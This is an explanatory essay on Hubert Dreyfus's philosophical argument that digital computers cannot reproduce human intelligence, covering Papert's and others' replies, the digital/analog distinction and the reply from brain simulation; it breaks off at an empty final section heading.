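# Dreyfus's argument that digital computers cannot reproduce human intelligence, and the reply from the human brain

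## Digital machines, analog machines and the early claims for artificial intelligence

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who spent much of his career arguing that digital computers would fall short of human intelligence. He held that people do not think by performing operations on separate, explicit items of data, which is all a digital computer can do. The usual reply is that the brain is a physical thing and has general intelligence, the ability to cope with the open range of tasks and situations that people cope with. A computer that can calculate what physical things do should therefore be able to reproduce that intelligence. Dreyfus stated this reply himself in 1965 and granted most of it, but denied that it helped the people who were then trying to write intelligent programs.

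Dreyfus's argument and the reply to it both rest on the distinction between digital and analog computers. Engineers in the 1960s knew this distinction well, but few people now have reason to learn it.

### Digital and analog computers

A digital computer represents information by discrete states, such as a switch that is on or off, and changes those states step by step according to a program. An analog computer represents quantities by continuous physical variables, such as voltages or lengths, and solves a problem by letting them change until someone can measure the result. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) takes the slide rule as a typical analog computer. Its user multiplies two numbers without counting, by laying two lengths proportional to their logarithms end to end and reading off the total. His example of an early digital machine is the one Howard Aiken built in 1944, which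 had about 3,000 telephone relays, each open or closed.

The line between digital and analog machines is partly a matter of convenience. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of digital machines, pointed out in 1950 that strictly speaking no machine is discrete, because every real switch passes through intermediate positions. Engineers ignore these positions because the end positions are far enough apart not to be confused.

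The difference between digital and analog machines is clearer when both solve the same problem. In this example, the problem is to find the shortest route from town S to town T, using roads that also pass through towns A and B. The road from S to A is 1 mile long, S to B is 4 miles, A to B is 2, A to T is 5, and B to T is 1.

A digital program can keep a list of the shortest distance found so far from S to each town. It first enters 1 mile for A and 4 for B. It then takes the nearest town, A, and checks the roads out of it. B is 3 miles from S by way of A, so the program replaces the 4 with a 3, and it enters 6 for T. Next it takes B, finds that T is 1 mile further on, and replaces the 6 with a 4. The shortest route is S–A–B–T, which is 4 miles long, and every step in finding it was an operation on definite numbers.

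The analog machine for the same job is a circuit with a resistor in place of each road, with as many ohms as the road has miles, and a one-volt battery connected across S and T. Current spreads through all the routes at once and settles almost immediately. About 0.31 amperes flow from S to A and 0.17 from S to B. At A, the current divides, with about 0.17 amperes going to B and 0.14 straight to T. Following the stronger current at each junction gives the route S–A–B–T. No part of the circuit lists or compares the routes. For this reason, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) mentions a resistor network, in a single clause, as an example of a device that handles a problem globally, whereas a digital computer would go through it piece by piece.

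The plain resistor version is not fully reliable, because if many longish roads fan out from one town, their combined current can exceed the current on a single shorter road elsewhere. *Solving the shortest path problem using an analog network* (Bu and Chiueh, 1999) proposed a circuit of diodes with adjustable turn-on voltages, laid out in the same pattern as the road network. If each diode's turn-on voltage represents the length of a road, the shortest route is the first to carry current as the voltage across the ends rises. The idea was already known when Dreyfus wrote. *An Analog Computer for Finding an Optimum Route Through a Communication Network* (Rapaport and Abramson, 1959) had described an analog machine that could, for instance, route a call through the smallest number of switching centres.

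There is also a third way to get the answer, and much of the later argument depends on it. A digital computer can calculate what the circuit does. Current does not pile up at a junction, so as much must flow out of A as flows in, and the same holds at B. Writing *a* and *b* for the voltages at A and B, this gives two equations:

$$17a - 5b = 10, \qquad 7b - 2a = 1$$

The solution is about 0.69 volts at A and 0.34 volts at B, and all the currents can be calculated from these voltages. These equations give only the final, settled state. To follow the settling as well, the program would divide time into short intervals and compute the voltages at each. Simulation, in the sense that matters for the brain, is this kind of calculation, in which a program computes the successive states of a system from a mathematical description of it. The program that simulates the circuit does not search for a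 route but solves equations, which the circuit itself does not do.

The circuit can only find routes. A digital computer can run the route-finding program and then the circuit simulation, since a new program gives it a new task. Turing called such machines universal because, speed aside, any one of them can imitate any other digital machine. Dreyfus accepted this, and in his 1972 book he added that a digital computer can also imitate an analog computer, provided that a precise mathematical function describes how the analog computer's output depends on its input.

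### Heuristic programs

A programmer who knows that a machine is universal still has to work out what program to write. For many problems the obvious program, which tries every possibility, would take far too long. In chess a player often has about thirty legal moves and the opponent about thirty replies to each, so two moves by each side can produce some 800,000 lines of play. In the mid-1950s Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, and Herbert Simon, a social scientist in Pittsburgh, turned instead to the rules of thumb that people use to solve logic problems, such as trying to replace a long expression with a shorter one. These rules often help but sometimes fail. A heuristic program uses explicit rules of this kind to search far fewer possibilities, but it is not guaranteed to find an answer.

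Newell and Simon's first program was the Logic Theorist. According to the biographical sketch in the National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*, they conceived it in December 1955, and it was the first heuristic problem-solving program. It worked backward from the formula it had to prove. It looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would become the target once suitable terms replaced its variables. If it found none, it looked for a known statement of the form "p implies q" in which q matched the target, then tried to prove p. It proved 38 of 52 theorems this way from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

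Dreyfus added that the logician Hao Wang had written a program without heuristics that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes. This is damaging to Newell, Shaw and Simon's program as a theorem prover, but less so to their stated aim of understanding how a mathematician finds a proof without knowing in advance whether one exists.

In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), which was meant to separate the heuristics from any particular subject. Its main method was means-ends analysis. The program compares the present state with the desired one, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces it. If something prevents the operation, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. Dreyfus quotes its designers' everyday example, in which a parent wants to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the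 car will not start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the parent has to tell the staff that one is needed, and can do so by telephone. The problems GPS actually solved were more modest, such as getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without the cannibals eating the missionaries, and other puzzles of about that difficulty.

Newell and Simon also asked people to think aloud while solving the same problems, and compared the transcripts with a printout of the program's steps. They called this work simulation too, by which they meant a program that goes through the same mental steps as a person, not one that calculates the physics of a brain. Dreyfus called this branch of research cognitive simulation, and used "artificial intelligence" for attempts to get intelligent results from a machine by any steps that worked.

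### Simon's four predictions

On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the talk as joint work, with a nod to the verse in Genesis about Jacob's voice to explain that Simon had merely done the speaking. He told his audience that machines able to think, learn and create already existed, and that the range of problems they could handle would, in a visible future, match the range of the human mind. He had examples. The extract that Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints mentions a computer that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, one that played fair checkers, several that knew the rudiments of chess, and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois, which composed music. Then came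 four predictions, each for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

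Dreyfus opened his 1965 paper with all four predictions and his 1972 book with three, leaving out the one about music. In 1965, two years before the deadline, he found that the programs fell far short of the predictions. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960, in what he called its last official bout. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a working translator. Among the successes was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which had beaten a former champion of Connecticut. Dreyfus thought it perhaps the most impressive work in the field.

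The builders of these programs knew about the trouble. Newell wrote in 1962 that most of the problems of organising such programs remained at least partly unsolved, and the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) describes how he turned increasingly to the inflexibilities that separated the early programs from a general theory of mind. Simon never took the predictions back, though no machine beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997. In 1998 the computer scientist Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where the chess prediction had appeared. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called all four predictions a highly successful exercise in futurology and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons.

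### Dreyfus and his publications

Dreyfus began to criticise the new research in artificial intelligence while teaching philosophy at MIT, one of its centres. His first publication on it was a half-page objection to a talk that Simon gave in 1961. He then went to RAND as a consultant and gave an informal talk there in August 1964, which grew into *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, dated December 1965. Paul Armer, who had hired him, had expected an impartial critic rather than an attack, and he held the paper back for a while before deciding that an unwelcome conclusion was no reason to suppress it. The title refers to alchemists who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Dreyfus thought that early successes with easy problems had misled AI researchers in the same way.

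Artificial intelligence researchers reacted badly to Dreyfus's paper. Simon resented seeing RAND's name on it, and Dreyfus recalled that colleagues in the field did not dare to have lunch with him. When he later lost a chess game to a program called Mac Hack, his critics used the loss against him. Dreyfus protested that he had never said a computer could not play chess, only that none yet played even at amateur level, which was true in 1965.

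The paper grew into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which gives much more space to the role of the body and the practical situation in intelligence. A revised edition followed in 1979, and MIT Press reissued the book in 1992, with a new introduction, as *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

### Three questions

People who argue about Dreyfus often confuse the questions of whether the brain is a digital computer, whether a digital computer could simulate a brain, and whether a digital computer could be intelligent without copying a brain. The answers can differ, as they do for the road network. The resistor circuit is not a digital computer, but a digital computer can simulate it by solving two equations. It can also find the shortest road without simulating the circuit, by keeping a list of distances. So a proof that brains work nothing like digital computers would not show that a digital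 computer cannot simulate a brain, or that it cannot be intelligent in some way of its own. In 1965 Dreyfus denied that the brain processes information digitally, and held that simulating it was possible in principle but impossible in practice. He left it partly to experiment whether digital machines could get the same results by their own methods, though he expected the limit to be near.

The distinction between "in principle" and "in practice" matters a good deal here. Something is possible in principle if logic and physical law allow it, and possible in practice if people could achieve it with knowledge, time and machines that they could really have. Chess shows how large the difference can be. The game is finite, so in principle a computer could work out every line of play to the end and never make a mistake, as Dreyfus said. But the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that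 there are around 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, and no machine will ever go through them all. A claim about what is possible in principle may therefore be true but useless to an engineer. Unlike an impossibility in principle, an impossibility in practice may be temporary, because a task beyond the machines of one decade may be routine for those of a later one.

An existence proof shows that something is possible by pointing to an actual case of it. The human brain is an existence proof that a physical thing can be intelligent, just as birds showed in 1890 that a body heavier than air could fly. But the existence of birds did not show how to build a flying machine, how long the work would take, or that a steam engine of the day was light enough to power one. The aeroplanes that eventually flew had rigid wings and propellers, which no bird has. In the summary of his 1965 paper, Dreyfus himself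 wrote that further progress would need "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the brain was their only existing prototype.

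## Dreyfus's case against discrete processing

Dreyfus thought that people solve hard problems by avoiding most of the search, not by searching faster or more cleverly than a program, and he concluded that artificial intelligence needed a different sort of computer. In 1965 he compared people with programs that played games, solved logic problems, translated languages and recognised patterns, and in each field he named a human ability that the programs lacked.

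### The human abilities

In chess the missing ability is fringe consciousness, the awareness that people have of things they are not attending to, such as a ticking clock that they notice only when it stops. Dreyfus took his chess example from a transcript, published by Newell and Simon, of a player thinking aloud. The player first remarks that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended, then works through a line of play in which he pushes a pawn, the bishop retreats, and a queen check wins the rook. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out" and agreed that programs do it too, but he denied that the player had found the rook that way. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers well under 100 positions before a move, and this player still had most of his analysis ahead of him. Dreyfus said that the player had "zeroed in" on the rook because cues from all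 over the board made that area look promising, though he never considered them one by one. Similarly, the front of a familiar house looks thicker than a facade because people are dimly aware of the house behind it.

Perhaps the player searched the board unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why the player would then stop at the rook and switch to a slow, awkward conscious search. A good unconscious search could have gone on to find the best move, and there was no point in consciously repeating a bad one. This overlooks the possibility that a quick, rough search finds a few candidates and a careful one then checks them. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a long, angry and unfinished memo, the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert pointed out that chess programs already had roughly this division, with one part picking out plausible moves and another exploring their consequences.

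Dreyfus thought that people solving problems can tell what is essential from what is not. When Newell and Simon compared the program GPS with a person on a logic problem, at one point both found the right rule for changing some signs. GPS applied it to the expression it had reached. The person went back and corrected his earlier use of the same rule, apparently because he saw that using it again would only undo what he had done. Newell and Simon admitted that nothing in GPS corresponded to this, and suggested giving the program a little hindsight. Dreyfus replied that a program that rechecked all its past steps would get hopelessly bogged down, and that the person must therefore have had some way of knowing which step mattered.

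Newell, Shaw and Simon also described a program that could plan. It first solved a simplified version of the problem, ignoring small differences such as that between "P or Q" and "Q or P", and then used the solution as an outline for the full problem. To make this possible, the programmers had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought that this sorting was the part that took insight, and that people had done it before the program began.

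Dreyfus took his translation example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the best-informed researchers in that field. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The sentence to translate is "The box was in the pen." A reader knows at once that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit into a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program would let a computer work this out, except by some trick that would fail on the next example. He called the idea of supplying the computer with a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", since the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite.

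Dreyfus added that people can understand a phrase without removing every ambiguity, an ability he called ambiguity tolerance. "Stand near me" means one distance to a child in a crowd and another, perhaps a mile, to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. Even in context the phrase is imprecise, but precise enough to get the right result. Dreyfus did not think that a machine could get round the problem by learning a language as children do, and he borrowed an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to explain why. If an adult points at a table and says "brown", a child who has no language yet cannot tell whether the word means the colour, the shape, the size or the kind of object. Wittgenstein's answer was that the child already shares some of the adult's goals and interests, so what they are doing together helps to settle the meaning.

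Pattern recognition draws on all three abilities, a combination Dreyfus called perspicuous grouping. People recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical Cézanne, though the two need not share any exact feature. Wittgenstein compared such cases to the resemblances within a family, where one member has the build, another the eyes and another the walk. A fixed list of features would not capture the family, because someone could always imagine a new member who resembles the others without exactly matching any of them. Dreyfus contrasted this with brain-injured patients who could identify a triangle only by counting its sides and reasoning that a three-sided figure is a triangle. He said these patients proceeded like a digital computer and could not cope with everyday life.

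Papert was not persuaded by Dreyfus's point about the missing common feature. He observed that even two views of the same person have no exactly similar trait, so even the crudest face-recognition program could not work by exact matches. If people recognise a relative by way of intermediate cases, a program might do the same. Thomas Evans had already written a program that solved geometric analogy puzzles by finding the changes that turn one figure into another, and Papert saw no reason why this method should not work for noses and cheeks. He acknowledged that he had no program that did this.

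### The horse race, the planning regress and the circle of context

These comparisons show at most that people and programs of the 1960s worked differently. Dreyfus conceded that nobody could say in advance how close clever heuristics might come to human results. To show that there was still a limit, he turned from how computers process information to the information itself. He argued that everyday problems do not come in the definite, separate items that a digital computer needs, and that anyone who tries to put them in that form runs into a contradiction.

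Dreyfus's example for game playing is betting on horses. A bettor can usually go by the horse's age, its jockey and its past performance, and Dreyfus allowed that a machine with these facts might do better than the average handicapper. But sometimes the race depends on something else, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. If the machine examines every fact that might matter, it will never finish its calculations. If it leaves some out, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. It can't try the omitted facts at random either, because it would need a list to choose from, and nobody can write a complete one. Chess is different because its rules fix all the possible positions in advance.

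Papert replied that people leave things out too, and that anyone who is not superhumanly quick and well informed will sometimes do worse than another person, or even than an unintelligent machine. This is a good answer to the second half of Dreyfus's dilemma, which compares the machine with whichever person happens to think of the goldenrod, but it does not explain how that person thought of it without going through a list. Papert also complained that Dreyfus seemed to know only one way of searching a list, reading every item, although even a telephone directory is in alphabetical order. But alphabetical order helps only someone who already knows which name to look up, and the bettor must first realize that goldenrod is worth looking up.

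The difficulty in problem solving is an infinite regress. A real problem does not come with its relevant facts and essential operations already marked. A planning program might work these out, but to do so it would need to distinguish the essential from the inessential. Either the programmers make this distinction for it, as Newell, Shaw and Simon did, or a higher planning program has to make it, and that program needs a still higher one, and so on.

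According to Dreyfus, people escape the regress because they have needs. What is essential depends on a person's goals, and the goals depend on needs, which are often vague at first. Someone may feel only that something is unsatisfactory. In his account, this feeling guides their search before they can say what they want. They might try eating, then reading, and discover only when a friend calls that they had wanted company. Until then they could not have stated the goal, even to themselves, so no programmer could have entered it as data at the start.

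In language, the meaning of a word depends on its context, but the context consists largely of other words, whose meanings depend in turn on that word. A machine that can handle only definite meanings would have to determine the meaning of every other word before it could determine the meaning of any one. Dreyfus found the same circularity in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on things like who has the initiative and whether a forced mate is possible, and a precise definition of these would eventually have to mention which pieces are in danger. A human player makes the idea of danger only as exact as the decision requires.

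Papert answered with a pair of equations:

$$x + y = 101, \qquad x - y = 99$$

Here too *x* depends on *y* and *y* depends on *x*, but adding the equations gives 2*x* = 200, so *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. Something can also be validly defined in terms of itself. Programmers often define the factorial of a number *n* as *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1, and the factorial of 0 as 1. The factorial of 3 is then 3 × 2 × 1 × 1, or 6. The definition isn't circular, because each step uses a smaller number. Papert thought that Dreyfus had confused two meanings of "determinate". The symbol *x* is determinate as a symbol, and a program can work with it before anybody knows which number it stands for.

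This answers the circle as a logical objection, but the practical difficulty remains, because someone has to write the equations. Nobody in 1968 could write down how the meanings of "box", "pen" and "toy" depend on one another, and Papert agreed that resolving such ambiguities was a serious problem. But people may overcome a lack of knowledge about words, which they could not do with a contradiction.

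Papert's general complaint, which he called the "unthinkable fallacy", was that when Dreyfus could not think of an algorithm, he concluded that there was none. One example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the short strokes at their ends. Dreyfus had written that a machine scanning the lines point by point would perceive them as equal. Papert replied that some actual programs were subject to an illusion in the same direction as the human one, because a program that looks for a line must also look at the space around it. Dreyfus had also claimed that a machine could not see a wire drawing of a cube as facing first one way and then the other. Papert said that a program by Adolfo Guzman, which combined ambiguous local clues into an interpretation of whole solid objects, could easily do this.

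Papert is right about the illusion and the cube, since Dreyfus simply asserted what any machine would do. The planning regress is harder to dismiss this way, because Dreyfus gave a reason why programs of a certain kind must fail. His opponents also often made the opposite inference. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, whose 1963 anthology collected the best-known early work, saw no reason to think that computers would never reach human intelligence, since nobody had proved there was an obstacle. Dreyfus rewrote their statement as the words of a fifteenth-century alchemist, confident of finding the philosopher's stone because nobody had proved that it did not exist. Their inference is no stronger than concluding that machine intelligence is impossible because nobody has found a program that achieves it.

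### Rules for applying rules

The planning regress is one case of a more general problem about rules, which Dreyfus traced in the history of ideas that opens his 1972 book. Socrates asks Euthyphro for a standard of piety by which he can judge any action. Plato wanted all knowledge stated as explicit definitions of this kind, but his rules still relied on people understanding the words in them. Aristotle remarked that no formula determines how far a man may go wrong before he deserves blame, and that people have to rely on perception to judge the individual case. Marvin Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, noted the same difficulty in his own definition of a procedure, which left "some person or agent" to interpret the rules.

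"Stand near me" shows how the regress begins. Someone turning the request into a rule might define "near" as within a metre. That works for the child in the crowd but not at Los Alamos, so a second rule has to increase the distance when there is danger. Somebody must then judge what counts as danger, and a rule for that will contain more words that need judgement. Each new rule settles some cases but leaves others that still need judgement.

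A digital computer avoids this regress when it carries out its own instructions, because its rules apply to data so simple that nothing remains to interpret, such as whether a switch is open or closed. Programmers could therefore end the regress if they could break every situation down into facts of this kind, which mean the same in any context. Dreyfus denied that there are any such facts. He wrote that people experience objects "as already interrelated and full of meaning", rather than first taking in isolated facts and then giving them significance. Someone who sees a playpen, for example, sees a thing for keeping a small child in, and its size and bars matter because of that purpose.

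Dreyfus argued that physics does not supply the kind of facts the programs needed, even though the mass of a toy box is the same in every context. He held that physics describes continuously changing patterns of energy, so someone still has to say which patterns are boxes or pens and which of their properties matter. Starting with boxes and pens instead already relies on a human grasp of the situation. He concluded that people do not receive the discrete, meaningful inputs that the programs required, at the level of either physics or everyday objects.

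### The four assumptions

In 1965 Dreyfus had attributed a single assumption to artificial intelligence researchers, that all thinking consists of simple, determinate operations. He called it associationist, after the psychologists who explained thought by associations between ideas. In 1972 Dreyfus divided it into four:

1. The biological assumption is that at some level, usually that of the neurons, the brain processes information in discrete operations, by means of something like on/off switches.
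2. The psychological assumption is that the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules.
3. The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can express all knowledge, so that whatever people understand, they could in principle state as logical relations.
4. The ontological assumption is that the world, so far as it matters for intelligence, consists of facts that are independent of one another and of the situation.

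He regarded the first as a question for neurophysiologists, and thought their evidence already counted against it. He considered the other three philosophical. He objected that researchers treated all four as axioms when they were only hypotheses, and so took every failure as a reason for more programming and never as evidence against the hypothesis.

Cycling illustrates the difference between the psychological and the epistemological assumption. To stay upright, a cyclist steers along a series of curves whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the curves need to be only a quarter as sharp. Cyclists do not follow this rule consciously, and Dreyfus saw no reason to suppose that they follow it unconsciously. If the rule only describes the path they take, and not how they steer, the psychological assumption is false of them. The epistemological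 assumption might still be true, and a robot might ride a bicycle by calculating the curves. The epistemological assumption therefore mattered more to researchers who wanted intelligent results from a machine and did not care whether it worked like a person.

Dreyfus objected that describing an ability is different from exercising it. Noam Chomsky and other linguists had found formal rules for much of what makes a sentence grammatical. These rules leave out how people use particular sentences on particular occasions, and Dreyfus denied that a theory of this kind could enable a machine to speak appropriately from moment to moment.

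In 1950 Turing had considered the related objection that people cannot be machines because nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable situation. He distinguished rules of conduct, which prescribe what a person should do, from laws of behaviour, which describe what the person will in fact do. He was willing to grant that there is no complete set of rules of conduct, but thought it much harder to be sure that there are no complete laws of behaviour.

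Dreyfus accepted this as an answer to the original objection, but asked why the burden of proof should fall on those who doubt that there are such laws. He also found "laws of behaviour" ambiguous. If behaviour means what people ordinarily do, such as making a promise or placing a bet, it is certainly orderly, but the order may not take the form of rules that a programmer could write down. If behaviour means the physical movements of a human body, it presumably does obey laws, and a computer could in principle calculate it from them. But the same is true of aeroplanes and boats, and calculating how a body moves is not the same as working out what to say or where to place a bet. Dreyfus's distinction is sound, and it means that Turing's remark does not directly support heuristic programs. It still leaves open whether rules for ordinary behaviour exist, and Turing had claimed only that the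 question was open.

### The four areas of intelligent activity

In 1965, Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and made a different prediction about how computers would perform in each. He did not predict that they would fail at everything.

| Area | What marks it | Examples | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Meaning and context make no difference; people learn by repetition | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Digital computers can do it |
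| II. Non-formal | Success depends on meaning and context that nobody has made explicit; people learn from examples | Riddles, translating ordinary language, recognising varied or distorted patterns | Digital computers cannot do it |
| III. Simple formal | All meanings are explicit and independent of context; people mostly learn by rule | Nim, checkers, reading a typed page | Digital computers will make further progress |
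| IV. Complex formal | The rules are explicit, but the possibilities are too many to work through; people learn by rule and practice | Chess, go, mathematics in which no mechanical method settles every question | Digital computers can do it only to a small extent |

The division explains why the field had begun so well. Researchers had started in areas I and III, where a computer does not need the human abilities, and assumed that areas II and IV were no different. Dreyfus thought that a chess program would stay weak because, once it could no longer examine every line, its programmers had to copy methods from area II, such as judging a position as a whole. He recommended that people and computers work together instead. A chess player who zeroed in on the interesting part of the board and left the counting out to a machine would be a formidable opponent.

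Papert attacked the boundary between areas III and IV through its most specific example, the contrast between checkers and chess. Dreyfus had written that in checkers a program can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Even at a low estimate of five legal moves per turn on average, twenty moves give 5<sup>20</sup>, or about 95 trillion, lines of play. A computer that examined one every millionth of a second would need three years to make a single move. If Dreyfus meant only that a program sometimes looks twenty moves ahead when the moves are forced, the same is true of chess. The two games therefore differ in degree, and how far a program gets in either depends partly on the size of the computer. Papert noted that Dreyfus never asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

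A strong chess program would refute Dreyfus's prediction for area IV but not necessarily his theory, because he had said that the difference between areas III and IV need not be absolute. His prediction for area II matters most to his case. He based it on a claim of principle, that the information in non-formal activities is not discrete.

### Two senses of "discrete"

Data in a digital computer are discrete in the sense that the machine stores them as binary numbers. Data are discrete in a second sense if each item is an explicit statement that holds regardless of context, such as "this horse is four years old". A digital photograph of a face is discrete only in the first sense. It consists of millions of binary digits, but none of them means that the nose is large.

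In 1965 Dreyfus moved from one sense to the other without comment. He wrote that a digital computer "by definition lacks this ambiguity tolerance", although the definition requires only separate states, whatever they represent. Papert's story of a computer that sorts building blocks shows the mistake. Someone who watches the machine without seeing its program may never work out exactly how it sorts them. Papert suggested that reading the program may not help either, because it consists of instructions for moving numbers about, and nothing in it looks like "if six edges are visible, then it is a block". He imagined an observer who, not knowing what was inside a computer, declared that no program could simulate one.

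By 1972 Dreyfus was more careful, writing that the distinction between digital and analog processing does not depend on the hardware. He called processing digital if each element stands for a symbol in a descriptive language. He also considered that the brain might be a large array of randomly connected neurons, like the perceptron, an early neural network. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. Dreyfus agreed that a digital computer can simulate such a network, but said that the simulating program is "in no sense a heuristic program". There might also be no series of rule-governed steps that described what the network did. By his own account, then, the problem is explicit rules and facts, not binary numbers.

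Bar-Hillel's sentence can show how a network differs from a heuristic program. Suppose that a single unit classifies "pen" as a playpen or a writing pen by adding up a number for each nearby word. With invented numbers, if "toy" counts 1.2, "box" 0.5 and "in" 0.2, the total is 1.9, and a total above zero means a playpen. If the nearby words are instead "ink", which counts −2.0, and "in", the total is −1.8, which means a writing pen. Nobody has to enter these numbers, because the program changes them slightly after each wrong answer during training. In a unit this simple, a person could still read the −2.0 as a rule about ink, but in a network with many layers, each number affects the answer only in combination with a great many others, and usually none of them corresponds to any rule or fact that a person could state.

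Several of Dreyfus's arguments no longer work against a program of this kind. The circle of word and context disappears because the unit adds up all the clues at once and does not have to settle the meaning of one word before considering the next. The planning regress no longer begins in the same way, since nobody has to write down which features are essential. The regress of rules ends in arithmetic, which needs no interpretation. It can end there without context-free facts about pens because the numbers do not state facts about pens. Dreyfus thought a digital computer might reproduce intelligent behaviour only by applying logical operations to data about the world or by solving the physical equations of the nervous system. A trained network does not solve those equations. The computer does use logical operations to carry out the network's arithmetic, but these are not the rules about words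 and things that he was attacking.

Dreyfus's horse race example still holds in part. A network does not go through a list of possible factors, so Dreyfus can no longer say that it would never finish. But if its data contain no trace of the jockey's quarrel, the quarrel cannot affect its bet, just as it cannot affect the bet of a person who has not heard about it. The example of Wittgenstein's child raises a harder problem for machines that learn. Any set of examples fits more than one meaning of "brown", and Dreyfus thought that people settle on the right one because they share a way of life with their teachers. Experiments can determine whether a machine could do so from a larger number of examples.

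The argument from indeterminate needs is the least affected, because it does not depend on how a program stores information. Somebody has to choose a measure of success before training starts. A person who is vaguely dissatisfied has no such measure and may find out what they wanted only when they get it. This difference limits a machine less than Dreyfus supposed, because in chess or translation other people can judge the result, and a machine does not need to want anything to produce a good one. The argument applies to activities in which working out what to aim at is part of the task.

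## The reply from the existence of the human brain

### How Dreyfus stated the reply

The human brain sees the ambiguous cube as facing one way and then the other, notices the undefended rook and understands "The box was in the pen." In 1965 Dreyfus considered what this implies for digital computers, and made his opponents' case more carefully than they had. He was answering Edward Feigenbaum, who had written that human thinking consists wholly of information processes in the nervous system, that these processes are "perfectly explicable", and that digital computers can therefore carry them out. Feigenbaum gave no argument for this, so Dreyfus looked for one.

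He assumed that the brain obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, which he thought there was every reason to believe. If so, people should be able to build a device that works the same way. He suggested an analog computer made of ion solutions whose electrical properties change with the local concentration of what is dissolved in them. Donald MacKay, who studied both brains and computing machines, had already warned that some kind of "wet" engineering might prove inevitable. Anyone who knew what the solutions were and how they worked could in principle write equations describing them, and a "dry" digital computer could solve those equations. With enough memory and time, it could then do all the information processing that a brain does, "whether formalizable or not".

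Dreyfus accepted this conclusion. He called it a "fundamental truth" that a digital computer can in principle simulate every form of information processing. His one reservation was in a footnote, where he mentioned the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that intelligent behaviour depends on having a body. He did not defend that view in the 1965 paper.

But Dreyfus denied that the conclusion supports the belief that people unconsciously search and sort their way to an answer. A computer's ability to break a process into steps does not show that the process happens in steps. An ion solution reaches equilibrium in moments, while a digital computer might need centuries to calculate the same change step by step. The solution simply settles, as the current does in the resistor circuit used to find the shortest road, and it would be absurd to say that it had raced through all those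 steps or used a clever shortcut.

Dreyfus also gave two reasons why the conclusion did not help people trying to write intelligent programs. First, the simulation would be on the wrong level, because a computer solving the equations of brain chemistry handles information about chemicals, not chess. Second, nobody knew the equations, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. He concluded that simulating the brain was impossible in practice, and that artificial intelligence researchers had lost the only argument that gave them any particular reason for hope.

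### Six premises and four conclusions

Dreyfus's version runs several steps together. Written out in full, the reply has six premises:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. Their brains produce it.
3. The brain is a physical thing, and everything it does follows from physical processes under physical law.
4. Mathematics can describe these processes.
5. A digital computer can calculate what the descriptions imply, closely enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour.
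6. People can afford the calculation, in knowledge, time and machines.

These premises support four conclusions, each stronger than the one before. It is easy to argue for a weaker conclusion and then claim a stronger one.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Some physical thing can be intelligent | Premises 1 to 3 |
| An artefact could be intelligent | Premises 1 to 3, and the assumption that it makes no difference whether a thing grew or somebody made it |
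| A digital computer could be intelligent | Premises 1 to 5, and the assumption that anything that behaves as the brain does is intelligent |
| People can build an intelligent digital computer | Premises 1 to 6, and the same assumption about behaviour |

If a physical thing can be intelligent, it is a small step to say that an artefact can be too. Under physical law, two objects with the same parts in the same arrangement and the same surroundings have the same range of behaviour, whatever their history. A chemist who could assemble a brain molecule by molecule would not need to understand it or write down any equations. But the resulting brain would not be a digital computer, and neither would Dreyfus's tank of ion solutions.

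For the reply to apply to digital computers, its defender has to show that a machine with discrete states can approximate continuous processes closely enough. The assumption about behaviour can also be disputed, and Dreyfus's complaint about the wrong level is one way to do so. But general intelligence is an ability to cope with tasks and situations, so a computer that behaved as a brain does in all of them would have it.

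Dreyfus accepted the first five premises, apart from his footnote about the body, and rejected the sixth. He therefore disagreed with people who appeal to the brain much less than they tend to suppose. He had said himself that the brain is a physical thing, so pointing this out is no objection to his argument. An effective objection would have to show that the calculation is feasible, or that people can build intelligent machines without it.

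### Earlier and later versions

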